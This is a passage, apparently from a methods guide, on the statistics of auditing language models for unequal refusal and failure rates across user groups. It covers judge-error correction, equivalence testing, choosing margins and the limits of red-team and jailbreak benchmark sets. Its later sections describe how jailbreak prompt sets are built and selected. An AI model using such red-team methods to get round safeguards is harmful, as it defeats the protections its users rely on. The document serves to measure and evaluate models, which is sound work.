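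Unintelligible answers cause a similar problem in languages that a model handles badly. An auditor may mistake incomplete or incoherent text for a safe refusal, though the model has only failed to help, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". In Dahir's Somali benchmark, 30 to 91 of each model's 100 Somali responses were unclear, but none of the English ones were. Qwen refused 25% of all the Somali prompts but 86% of those to which it gave an interpretable response. The 25% figure describes what Somali speakers receive, while the 86% figure comes closer to measuring whether the model's safety training carries over to Somali.

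An auditor should record at least four outcomes (refusal, partial answer, full answer and unintelligible), choose the main comparison in advance and report how the gap changes under other comparisons. Responses that the judge declines to label need a human label. Dahir's judge, a version of Claude, declined to label 12 English responses and 22 Somali ones, so dropping them would have removed more Somali data than English data.

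Failures are harder to label than refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models label the same responses. Across models and benchmarks, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their failure rates had a correlation of only 0.356. Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% by the first judge's labels and 1.12% by the second's. That difference is about six times the 0.16-point gap in failure rates between toxic prompts about women and about Muslims, as labelled by the first judge. The judges disagreed mostly on responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

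One of the researchers checked 50 disagreements and reported agreeing with the first judge in 47 cases and the second in 41. The two figures can't both be right if the judges gave different labels every time, because a human label can match only one of them. The check may have counted refusals and safe answers as the same outcome. It also doesn't show whether either judge is equally accurate for every group.

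### Checking labels by hand

Haq and Saldías validated their list of refusal phrases more thoroughly than most. Two reviewers labelled 504 responses, 42 from each available combination of model, topic and predicted label. The list had flagged 168 of these as refusals, and both reviewers agreed with every flag. Among the 336 unflagged responses, one reviewer found three missed refusals and the other found two. Haq and Saldías report an average sensitivity of 98.5%.

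That figure applies to the sample, in which flagged responses were heavily over-represented. Gemma produced 11,463 unflagged responses, and the reviewers saw 168 of them. If all the missed refusals were Gemma's, the sample implies roughly 140 to 200 missed refusals in the full dataset, and a sensitivity of 89% to 93%. With three misses in 168, sampling error extends the 95% interval for sensitivity down to about 75%.

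The sample was also not balanced by identity or dialect. On average, 168 flagged responses would include about 61 from users who said they were Black, but only two from the Singlish version. The sample would also include about 32 unflagged Singlish responses. If the list missed refusals in 2% of all unflagged Singlish responses, Singlish's refusal rate would be about 2.8% instead of 0.8%, but a sample of 32 would contain no missed refusals about half the time. To check a gap between groups, an auditor should sample flagged and unflagged responses separately within each group, then weight the results by how common each kind is in that group.

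### Correcting the judge

When an auditor knows the judge's error rates, reversing the first formula in this section recovers the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The correction changes an observed rate of 9.04% to (0.0904 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines this correction, which dates from 1978, with an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. In the paper's simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, and corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time.

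*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. For example, if the limit is 10%, people might label 1,000 responses and find 80 failures, while the judge labels another 10,000.

1. The judge labels the 1,000 human-labelled responses too. Suppose this gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98.
2. The auditor converts the limit into the rate that this judge would report for a model exactly at 10%, which is 0.90 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%.
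3. The auditor lowers that figure to allow for chance error in the judge's 10,000 labels and in the estimates of its sensitivity and specificity. At the 5% significance level, this gives 9.8%.
4. The model passes if the judge labels fewer than 9.8% of the 10,000 responses as failures.

The model's corrected failure rate must therefore be below about 8.8%. If the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly, the limit would be 9.4%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating those rates the "oracle gap". With the 1,000 human labels alone, the observed rate would have to be below 8.4%, so the judge helps a little.

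A judge does not always help. For large samples, Feng and colleagues prove that their test is more powerful than using the human labels alone only if

(Se + Sp − 1)² > [ α² × Se(1 − Se)/*R* + (1 − α)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − *R*) ] / [ *R*(1 − *R*) ],

where α is the limit and *R* is the true failure rate. For *R* = 8% in this example, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 0.39. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, they would be 0.56 and 0.84, and the auditor would do better to ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven language models met their similar condition when judging which of two chatbot responses people preferred, a harder task than spotting refusals.

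### How many human labels per group

To compare two groups, the auditor corrects each group's rate with its own estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If people label *m* randomly chosen responses from a group, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper implies that uncertainty about the judge adds

[ (1 − *p*) × Sp(1 − Sp) + *p* × Se(1 − Se) ] / [ *m* × (Se + Sp − 1)² ]

to the variance of that group's corrected rate. For the judge with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.98, this is 0.030/*m* for group A and 0.033/*m* for group B. The table adds the two together. The last column also includes chance error from the prompts.

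| Human labels per group | 95% margin on the gap from the judge alone | Judge-labelled prompts per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.9 points | No number is enough |
| 270 | ±3.0 points | No number is enough |
| 650 | ±1.9 points | 9,900 |
| 800 | ±1.7 points | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | ±1.5 points | 3,500 |

With about 270 human labels per group, uncertainty about the judge is as large as the gap, which leaves no room for any other error. To reach 80% power, the auditor needs at least 545 human labels per group, even with unlimited prompts. Without a judge, 1,059 human labels per group would be enough, so using this judge can reduce human labelling by at most about half. There is no reduction unless the auditor has more than about 3,300 prompts per group.

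Choosing responses so that refusals make up more of the human-labelled set, as Lee and colleagues suggest, would reduce the minimum only from 545 to about 510. *Prediction-powered inference* reduces it more. This method starts from the human-labelled rate and uses the judge's labels to reduce that rate's chance error. Feng and colleagues found it usually more powerful than their own test. In the running example, a version that adjusts the weight on the judge's labels would need at least 360 human labels per group. Lee and colleagues warn that the method becomes biased if refusals are more common in the human-labelled set than in the audit, so the auditor should draw the human-labelled responses at random from each group's own results.

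A more accurate judge would need fewer human labels, but the auditor has to show that it is accurate. Even if the judge made no mistakes on 100 answers, its false-refusal rate could still be 3% or more. The auditor needs about 300 answers per group, all judged correctly, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Feng and colleagues also warn against choosing a judge and estimating its error rates on the same labels, because the judge that scores best on a small set does so partly by luck.

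## Showing that two rates are close enough to count as equal

An auditor who finds no significant gap may want to report that the model treats both groups alike. That claim needs an equivalence test, which the model passes only if the data rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin. If the refusal rate is 5% in both groups, the test needs about 904 prompts per group for a margin of 3 percentage points and 8,136 for a margin of 1 point.

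### Why "no significant difference" rewards small samples

Suppose an auditor declares parity whenever the gap is not significant at the 5% level. The table compares that rule with an equivalence test that has a 2-point margin.

| Prompts per group | True rates 5% and 8%: no significant gap | True rates 5% and 8%: passes equivalence test | Both true rates 5%: passes equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
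| 100 | 87% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 500 | 51% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1,059 | 20% | under 1% | 36% |
| 2,034 | 3% | under 1% | 80% |
| 5,000 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

Under the significance rule, a developer whose model has a real 3-point gap would pass 87% of the time with 100 prompts per group but 3% with 2,034, so the developer would do best to test as little as possible. Under the equivalence test, a model tested on a small sample almost never passes, and a developer whose model is fair benefits from collecting more data.

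### Reversing the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is now a gap of at least the margin, *m*, in either direction. The usual procedure is called *two one-sided tests*, or TOST, and *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits it to Schuirmann and Westlake. Drug regulators use it to check that a generic medicine behaves like the original. The auditor tests each direction separately:

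- to reject a gap of −*m* or lower, (observed gap + *m*) / standard error must be above 1.645;
- to reject a gap of +*m* or higher, (observed gap − *m*) / standard error must be below −1.645.

The primer *Equivalence Tests* notes that these formulas are nearly the same as the ordinary test statistic. The only change is that the auditor measures the observed gap from the margin instead of from zero.

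Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which is the observed gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. Running two tests does not raise the chance of a false pass above 5%, because the model has to pass both, and if the true gap is beyond the margin in one direction, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that direction.

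In the earlier example of 5 refusals in 100 for each group, the observed gap is zero, but its standard error is 3.1 points and the 90% interval runs from −5.1 to +5.1. With a 2-point margin, each one-sided test has a statistic of 0.65 and a P value of 0.26. The data would narrowly fail to show equivalence even with a 5-point margin, which would let the model refuse group B twice as often as group A.

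If neither group has any refusals, the simple interval has zero width and the model would pass with any margin. An auditor with very low counts therefore needs an interval designed for such counts.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses a stricter standard to test whether a detector is equally accurate for speakers of different genders, ages and regions. It requires the 99% interval for the difference in accuracy between groups to lie within 2 points of zero, which cuts the chance of a false pass from 5% to 0.5%. At an error rate of 5%, this would raise the number of cases needed per group from 2,034 to about 3,534. According to the paper, even a random split into halves of 1,280 can give an interval wider than the margin.

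### How many prompts parity takes

Suppose both groups have the same true refusal rate, *p*, and the auditor sends *n* independent prompts for each. The observed gap then varies around zero with a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The model passes if the size of the observed gap, in either direction, is at most *m* minus 1.645 times the standard error.

For 80% power, 80% of observed gaps must fall in that range. In a normal distribution, the middle 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard errors of the centre, with 10% beyond on each side. The margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives

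*n* = [ *z*(1 − α) + *z*(1 − β/2) ]² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

Here α is 0.05 and β is 0.2. We halve β because chance can push the observed gap too far in either direction. The squared bracket is therefore 8.56. The table shows the number of prompts per group.

| Refusal rate in both groups | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 189 | 424 | 1,696 |
| 5% | 904 | 2,034 | 8,136 |
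| 20% | 3,045 | 6,852 | 27,405 |

The first row needs relatively few prompts only because the margins are large compared with the rate. At Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate of 0.34%, showing equivalence to within 0.1 points would take about 58,000 prompts per group.

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, an online tool for planning clinical trials, uses the same formula. In an example from UC Davis Health, with a success rate of 85% and a margin of 10 points, the tool gives 219 patients per group. Without halving β, the result would be 158, and the trial would have 60% power instead of 80%.

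If the variance is the same, showing parity within 3 points takes about 9% more prompts than detecting a 3-point gap. Here, parity takes fewer prompts (904, compared with 1,059 for detection) because group B's refusal rate is 5% in the parity calculation and 8% in the detection calculation, and outcomes vary less at lower rates.

The formula also assumes that the true gap is exactly zero, which is optimistic. A small true gap is already closer to one of the margins, and the number of prompts needed rises quickly as the gap grows. The table uses a 3-point margin and a 5% refusal rate for group A.

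| True rate for group B | Distance to the margin | Prompts per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 904 |
| 5.5% | 2.5 points | about 1,060 |
| 6% | 2 points | 1,606 |
| 7% | 1 point | 6,962 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 points | 28,904 |
| 8% | 0 | No number is enough |

If the true rates were 5% and 6%, an audit with 904 prompts per group would show parity only 57% of the time. An auditor should therefore base the sample size on the largest true gap at which a model should still reliably pass.

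When the true gap is at least 1 point, the far margin hardly affects the result, so the calculation uses *z*(1 − β), or 0.84, in place of 1.28. *Sample Size Calculator*, from the Indian veterinary research institute NIVEDI, uses 1.28 whatever the gap. For rates of 5% and 6%, it would give 2,225 prompts per group, which is cautious because the power would be about 90% instead of 80%.

Parity is harder to show across many groups. If nine groups are each within 2 points of a reference group, two of them could still be almost 4 points apart, so the auditor has to decide which pairs the claim covers. An auditor who claims parity only if every comparison passes doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because one failure defeats the claim, but does need more prompts. For nine comparisons with the reference group and a 2-point margin, about 3,700 prompts per group would give a fair model at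 least an 80% chance of passing them all.

Measurement errors that shrink the observed gap between groups are more dangerous in an equivalence test than in a search for gaps, because they help the model pass. The example judge from the previous section shrinks every gap to 88% of its true size, so a true gap of 2.2 points would measure as 1.9, inside the 2-point margin. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this by reducing the margin to 1.76 points, but this raises the requirement from 2,034 prompts per group to about 3,312. Prompts in which the model misses the cue to the user's group also shrink the measured gap.

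### Sixteen claims without a margin

Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run, and often say that the loss of accuracy is "negligible". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, treats these statements as claims of equivalence and works out what evidence they need. The original and compressed models answer the same questions, so the data are matched pairs, as they are when an auditor sends the same requests for two groups. With no true difference, the number of pairs is

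*n* = [ *z*(1 − α) + *z*(1 − β/2) ]² × *d* / *m*²,

where *d* is the share of discordant pairs. At the running example's discordance of 6%, showing parity takes 571 pairs for a 3-point margin and 1,285 for a 2-point margin. If the pairs come in clusters with the design effect of 2.8 calculated earlier, 1,285 becomes about 3,600. An auditor who ignored that clustering would pass a model whose true gap was exactly at the margin about 16% of the time instead of 5%.

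Singh's formula assumes a true difference of zero, which requires *z*(1 − β/2), but it uses *z*(1 − β). Its sample sizes therefore give 60% power, not the stated 80%. In the paper's main example, two methods of compressing the same model scored 0.58 percentage points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions, but 17.66% of the questions were answered correctly under only one of the methods. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 percentage points would take 2,730 questions, but the correct figure is about 3,781.

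Every sample size in the paper's planning tables needs to be 39% larger. With this correction, showing equivalence takes more questions than detecting a difference at the same margin, the opposite of the claim in the paper.

Singh then audited published claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. The claims came from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documents, and sixteen met the criteria.

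- None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that was itself a result of the evaluation.
- None released the answers to individual questions for the tasks in the claim, so nobody else could run the paired test.
- Five did not report enough, or not the right kind of result, for Singh to check the sample size.
- Ten of the remaining eleven had enough questions for a 2-point margin.

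The exception was the GPTQ paper, which introduced a popular compression method and tested it on 1,838 questions. None of the claims came with a discordance figure, so Singh borrowed values from similar comparisons and estimated that between 1,364 and 4,328 questions were needed, which left it unclear whether GPTQ had enough. With the correct formula the range is about 1,889 to 5,995, so GPTQ had too few even at the low end. The other ten would still have enough at the typical discordance. Most of these evaluations therefore had enough data that they could have supported a claim of equivalence, but no one declared a margin and ran the test.

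The larger public record provides weaker evidence. Singh found that about 7% of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original showed equivalence within 2 points, and 23% showed a significant difference. A few showed both, and 71% showed neither. The planning error does not affect these results, because they come from the test itself.

Equal totals can hide differences in individual answers. In 145 of the comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models had got different questions right. Similarly, a model could refuse 3% of requests only for group A and a different 3% only for group B. The refusal rates would be equal, but if the requests refused only for group B were all about medication, its members would have a reasonable complaint. An auditor who reports parity should give the discordance as well as the gap, as Singh recommends for compressed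 models.

### Pass, fail or insufficient information

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, build an equivalence test into a full audit procedure, for companies that set prices by algorithm. The auditor fixes the margin and every other design choice before looking at the data, and then reaches one of three verdicts:

- *pass* if the interval lies entirely within the margin;
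- *fail* if it lies entirely outside;
- *insufficient information* if it crosses the margin.

The third verdict does not count as a pass. It leads to more data collection or to some other step agreed in advance.

Their "fail" is a stronger finding than the "gap found" of the earlier sections, which required only that the 95% interval exclude zero. The table applies both rules to invented results, using a 2-point margin.

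| Refusals in group A and group B | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Earlier rule | Huang and Hooker's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 of 100 | −5.1 to +5.1 | Inconclusive | Insufficient information |
| 53 and 85 of 1,059 | +1.3 to +4.8 | Gap found | Insufficient information |
| 250 and 275 of 5,000 | −0.2 to +1.2 | Parity shown | Pass |
| 500 and 800 of 10,000 | +2.4 to +3.6 | Gap found | Fail |
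| 1,000 and 1,200 of 20,000 | +0.6 to +1.4 | Gap found, parity shown | Pass |

In the second row, the auditor can say that the model refuses group B more often, but not that the gap exceeds the margin. The audit would need about 7,500 prompts per group to have an 80% chance of a "fail" when the true rates are 5% and 8%. If the true gap equals the margin, about 90% of large audits will end with insufficient information no matter how many prompts they use, so the auditor needs a plan for that outcome.

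Huang and Hooker tried the procedure on quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, and all 34 failed. For the same driver, annual premiums were $34 to $158 higher in mostly non-white areas than in white areas of comparable risk. They present this as an illustration, because the data describe areas rather than individual customers.

Their planning formula has the same flaw as Singh's when the true disparity is zero. A company that used it to choose a sample size would have only a 60% chance of passing even if its prices were fair. Under this procedure, the company bears the consequences of that mistake.

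Huang and Hooker deliberately place the burden of proof on the company. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also allows a tolerance but starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the disparity is within the tolerance. A model then passes unless the data show otherwise. With a 2-point tolerance, a model that refused 5 of 100 prompts for one group and 8 of 100 for another would pass. This approach may suit an outside critic who has to prove a violation, but not a developer who claims parity.

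### Choosing the margin

The margin is a judgement about how much unequal treatment is tolerable, so it cannot be calculated. Auditors have justified their margins on several grounds, some of which apply poorly to refusals.

*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 percentage points because its designers allowed the same tolerance when they graded the puzzles' difficulty. All 12 models that scored above the minimum passed the equivalence test, including four with statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points. The margin makes sense for the puzzles, but in a refusal audit with a baseline of 5%, it would let group B's rate reach almost 15%.

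Researchers also commonly set the margin in standard deviations. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4.1 a year apart to see whether nine gaps between groups had changed. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, five of the nine passed the equivalence test. With 0.10, none did, although the paper notes that the sample was too small for some of those tests. Researchers often call an effect of 0.20 standard deviations small, but at a refusal rate of 5% it is 4.4 percentage points, enough for one group's rate to be nearly double the other's.

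Regulators sometimes set a threshold that can serve as the margin. Huang and Hooker take one of their margins from Colorado's draft insurance rules, which use a threshold of 5% of the price. For a refusal rate of 5%, the same relative margin would be 0.25 percentage points, and showing that two groups' rates differ by less than that would take about 130,000 prompts per group.

It is better to base the margin on its effect on users. A margin of 2 percentage points allows one group to get up to 20 more refusals per 1,000 requests than another, and whether that is tolerable depends on what people are asking for. An auditor might accept it for recipe suggestions but not for questions about emergency medicine. The developer benefits from a wide margin, so a regulator, a customer or representatives of the affected groups should have a say in setting it.

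The budget is a poor reason for choosing a margin. With 500 prompts per group and a refusal rate of 5%, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 4 percentage points. An auditor who picks 4 points for that reason is basing the largest acceptable disparity on the sample size.

A study's results are an even worse basis for choosing a margin. An earlier version of Singh's compression audit treated each source's largest reported difference as its margin. This raised the number of evaluations judged inadequate from one to five, later revised to four. Singh withdrew the analysis because the differences were measured results, and nobody had adopted them as standards.

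Without an agreed margin, the auditor can report the smallest one the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. This is the size of the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors. It is 5.1 percentage points for 5 refusals in 100 in each group, 8.7 for 5 in 100 against 8 in 100, and 1.6 for 53 in 1,059 in each group. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports its negative results in the same form. Giving two versions of an AI judge identical facts narrowed the difference between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data excluded an effect of 0.143 or more. Kaplan's test for changes in a model's behaviour likewise gives the size of the change it could miss when it finds "no change".

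Readers can compare such a bound with their own margins, but the audit counts as passed only if someone chose the margin without knowing the result.

### The four-fifths ratio

The best-known margin for group disparities comes from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Huang and Hooker convert this 0.80 threshold into a margin of ±0.223 on the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, so that the margin treats both groups symmetrically.

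The guidelines' legal standing is now in doubt. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed them from federal hiring rules after a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 that, according to OPM, found them unlawful and unconstitutional. The removal is likely to have little practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, but no final rule had appeared when the National Law Review described the plan.

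The four-fifths standard is hard to apply to refusals because the result depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Employers count the favourable outcome, which here is an answer. If the model refuses 5% of group A's requests and 8% of group B's, it answers 95% and 92%, a ratio of 0.97, which easily passes. The model could refuse 24% of group B's requests and still pass. Counting refusals instead gives a ratio of 5 to 8, or 0.63, which fails.

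The ratio of refusals is also very unstable at small counts. With 100 prompts per group, 4 refusals against 5 gives a ratio of 0.80, which meets the four-fifths standard, but one more refusal in the second group lowers the ratio to 0.67, which does not. If the true refusal rate were 5% for both groups, about 70% of audits of this size would show a ratio below four-fifths. With 1,059 prompts per group, about 24% still would. Under the guidelines, a larger difference may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

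An equivalence test accounts for chance, but it can require many prompts. If both groups have a refusal rate of 5%, showing that the ratio of the refusal rates lies between 0.80 and 1.25 takes about 6,500 prompts per group. Showing the same for the ratio of the answer rates takes about 19 prompts per group, because that range is so wide for answer rates that almost any model would pass.

### Does a margin license discrimination?

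One objection to using a margin is that any margin permits some disparity. With a 2-point margin and a 5% refusal rate for group A, a model could refuse group B almost 40% more often and still pass, and the developer could advertise it as fair. If group B sends a million requests a month, that is nearly 20,000 extra refusals a month.

A margin does allow some disparity, but an auditor cannot set it to zero. The sample size formula divides by the square of the margin, so the number of prompts needed grows without limit as the margin shrinks. A significance test also lets some disparity pass, but the auditor does not have to state how much, whereas critics can see and dispute a declared margin. With 100 prompts per group, a significance test has a good chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 12 percentage points or more, and with fewer prompts it misses even larger gaps.

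A model can pass even though the audit has found a real but small gap, as in the last row of the verdict table. The developer should still try to fix that gap. If the cause is a rule that blocks requests because they mention group B, the gap's small size doesn't justify the rule.

When a developer compares each new version of a model only with the previous one, small increases in the gap between groups can add up. If any increase of less than 1 point passes, the gap could grow by almost 5 points over five releases. The auditor can prevent this by applying the margin to the gap itself in every version.

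## What a red-team set can and cannot establish

A *red-team set* is a collection of prompts that people or software wrote, searched for or selected to provoke unsafe responses. Suppose a model gives no unsafe responses to 100 such prompts for group A and 100 for group B. Its true failure rate could still be almost 3% for either group. A larger set would narrow that range but would not correct for how the prompts were chosen, so it might still not show how often users in each group encounter a failure.

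### No failures in 100 prompts

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability that it fails on none of *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For 100 prompts the exact limit is 2.95%. (The Wilson interval in the first section reached 3.7%, mainly because it was two-sided and allowed only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

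The limit assumes independent prompts. If the 100 prompts were ten wordings each of ten requests, and the wordings always failed together, the auditor would have only ten trials and the limit would be 26%.

If the true failure rates are 0.2% for group A and 1% for group B, a test with 100 prompts per group has an 82% chance of finding no failures for group A and a 37% chance of finding none for group B. In 30% of audits, it would find no failures for either group, even though the model fails group B five times as often. Detecting this gap with 80% power takes about 1,462 prompts per group, by the sample-size formula for two proportions, and would produce about 3 failures for group A and 15 for group B.

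A result with no failures in either group can still pass an equivalence test if the margin is wide. If group B's failure rate were at least 2 points above group A's, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts per group would be at most 0.98^*n*, which falls below 5% at 149 prompts. An auditor who saw no failures at that sample size could therefore claim parity within 2 points. But failure rates of 0.2% and 2% would also count as parity under that margin. A margin of 0.5 points would require 598 prompts per group with no failures, and a model with a failure rate of 0.2% for both groups would produce that result only 9% of the time.

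### Where more prompts help

Kaur measures how far a clean result should change an auditor's mind by comparing the probability of that result under a high failure rate and a lower one. In the example, 100 clean prompts for group B are 2.2 times as likely if its failure rate is 0.2% as if it is 1%. An auditor who initially thought the two rates equally probable would still give the higher one a probability of 31%. After 366 clean prompts, that probability would fall below 5%.

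Kaur's calculations compare a failure rate with half that rate. The table shows how many independent prompts with no failures are needed to support each conclusion.

| Conclusion from a clean result | Higher rate 1% | Higher rate 0.1% | Higher rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence favours half the rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A clean result had less than a 5% chance at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
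| Evidence favours half the rate by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Evidence favours half the rate by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A few hundred prompts are therefore useful evidence about failures that occur 1% of the time. For failures a hundred times rarer, the auditor needs a hundred times as many prompts. Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone could realistically run. At that limit, if a failure rate is below about 0.0014%, a run with no failures favours half that rate over the rate itself by less than a factor of 2. The inverse relationship between the rate and the number of prompts doesn't depend on the assumed limit. In an audit of groups, these numbers apply to each group separately.

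Kaur then checked the sizes of eight safety test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Seven had the 299 prompts needed to make zero failures unlikely if the true failure rate were 1%, but none had the 2,995 needed if it were 0.1%. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power takes 4,670 prompts for each model or group, and the sets' power to detect it ranged from 15% to 59%. These figures depend only on the sets' sizes and the failure rates Kaur assumed. They also treat every prompt as independent, so the real power is probably lower. Two of the eight sets don't measure unsafe responses, since one tests over-refusal and the other consists of multiple-choice questions.

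Developers' reports often omit the numbers a reader would need for such a check. In a preliminary review of nine of them, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of failures and trials. None of the nine described how closely related the responses were. Kaur's proposed template for reporting a clean result includes both, along with the upper limit on the failure rate and the smallest effect the test could have detected.

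With 520 prompts and a higher rate of 1%, a clean result and a single failure both favour the lower rate, because the auditor would expect about five failures at 1%. Kaur's conclusion that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure therefore does not show that clean results can outweigh observed harm. By Kaur's formula, a single failure in 520 prompts counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. Below about 0.13%, the failure is stronger evidence than a clean result would have been.

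### How large the widely used sets are

Most public red-team sets contain a few hundred prompts. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, all single English sentences. *HarmBench* (2024) has 400 text requests and another 110 that include an image. AdvBench (2023) has 520 prompts.

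Two newer sets come from MLCommons, an association of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a general safety benchmark with 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones for official tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses 264 of the practice prompts to measure resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

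The table shows the smallest gap each set could detect with 80% power if an auditor divided its prompts equally among two or ten groups. It assumes independent prompts, a 5% error rate in one group, and a single comparison planned in advance.

| Set | Prompts | Two groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 100 | 20 points | 55 points |
| XSTest, unsafe | 200 | 12 points | 36 points |
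| XSTest, safe | 250 | 11 points | 31 points |
| MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 | 264 | 10 points | 31 points |
| HarmBench, text | 400 | 8 points | 23 points |
| AdvBench | 520 | 7 points | 19 points |
| AILuminate, official | 12,000 | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |

The figures for the smallest groups are rough, and an exact test would need even larger gaps. AILuminate is the only set here that could reliably detect the difference between failure rates of 0.2% and 1% in two groups. With ten groups, it would have 1,200 prompts per group, and the power would fall to about 72%.

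Using every prompt for every group makes better use of a set. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be only one short of the 521 matched pairs needed to detect the 3-point gap in the running example, but many of those prompts ask for the same thing. Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, or about nine prompts for each. If paired differences within a behaviour had a correlation of 0.2, the 520 pairs would be equivalent to about 200 independent ones, and the power would be about 41%. Removing similarly worded prompts doesn't solve this. *The Instability of Safety* filtered out near-identical text and still kept 491 AdvBench prompts.

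Red-team sets share prompts, so combining them gives fewer distinct prompts than the sum of their sizes. JailbreakBench, for example, took 18 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and another 27 from HarmBench and a related competition.

Even a large set has far fewer prompts for each kind of harm. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as hate or violent crime. If an auditor split one hazard's prompts between two groups, there would be enough to detect a gap of 4.6 percentage points. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", requires unsafe responses to no more than 0.1% of prompts, and the same threshold applies to single hazards. A model that gave one unsafe response to a hazard's 1,000 prompts would earn that grade for the hazard, although the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate would be 0.47%.

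The jailbreak benchmark has only 24 original prompts per hazard. Modifying each one in several ways produces more responses but no new requests. Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by hazard because, with so few original prompts and an automated judge that makes errors, they cannot give a proper margin of error. Comparing groups within one hazard would need the same caution.

### Prompts that somebody chose because they worked

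More prompts would not correct for selection. Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of all harmful requests for group A and 1% of those for group B, and a red team collects 20 prompts that work for each group. When the auditor runs the finished set, the model fails on all 40, so both measured failure rates are 100%. The result would be the same with 2,000 working prompts per group. The disparity was apparent only during the search, when a team drawing candidate prompts at random would have tried about 10,000 for group A and 2,000 for group B. To estimate the failure rates, the auditor needs a record of every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones.

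Real sets mix several kinds of selection. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-team sets. One had kept only the prompts whose responses an automated classifier labeled harmful. Another had built a set about social stigmas and kept the ones that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Ten reused existing sets, in some cases because earlier papers had used them, and so inherited earlier decisions about which harms to include. An interviewee who had collected prompts through public challenges said, "You can never say this is representative," because new ways of attacking models keep appearing.

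Maple and colleagues ran the practice prompts on 12 models and kept those to which at least two had responded unsafely. They then narrowed these to the 75 per hazard that the most models had handled safely, and two reviewers chose 24 that were clear and easy to modify. For each jailbreak technique, the team tested settings on three models and kept the most successful. This is a sensible way to find prompts that distinguish between models, but the resulting failure rates, 11.1% for the original prompts and 18.7% for the modified ones, do not estimate how often any group of users would receive an unsafe response.

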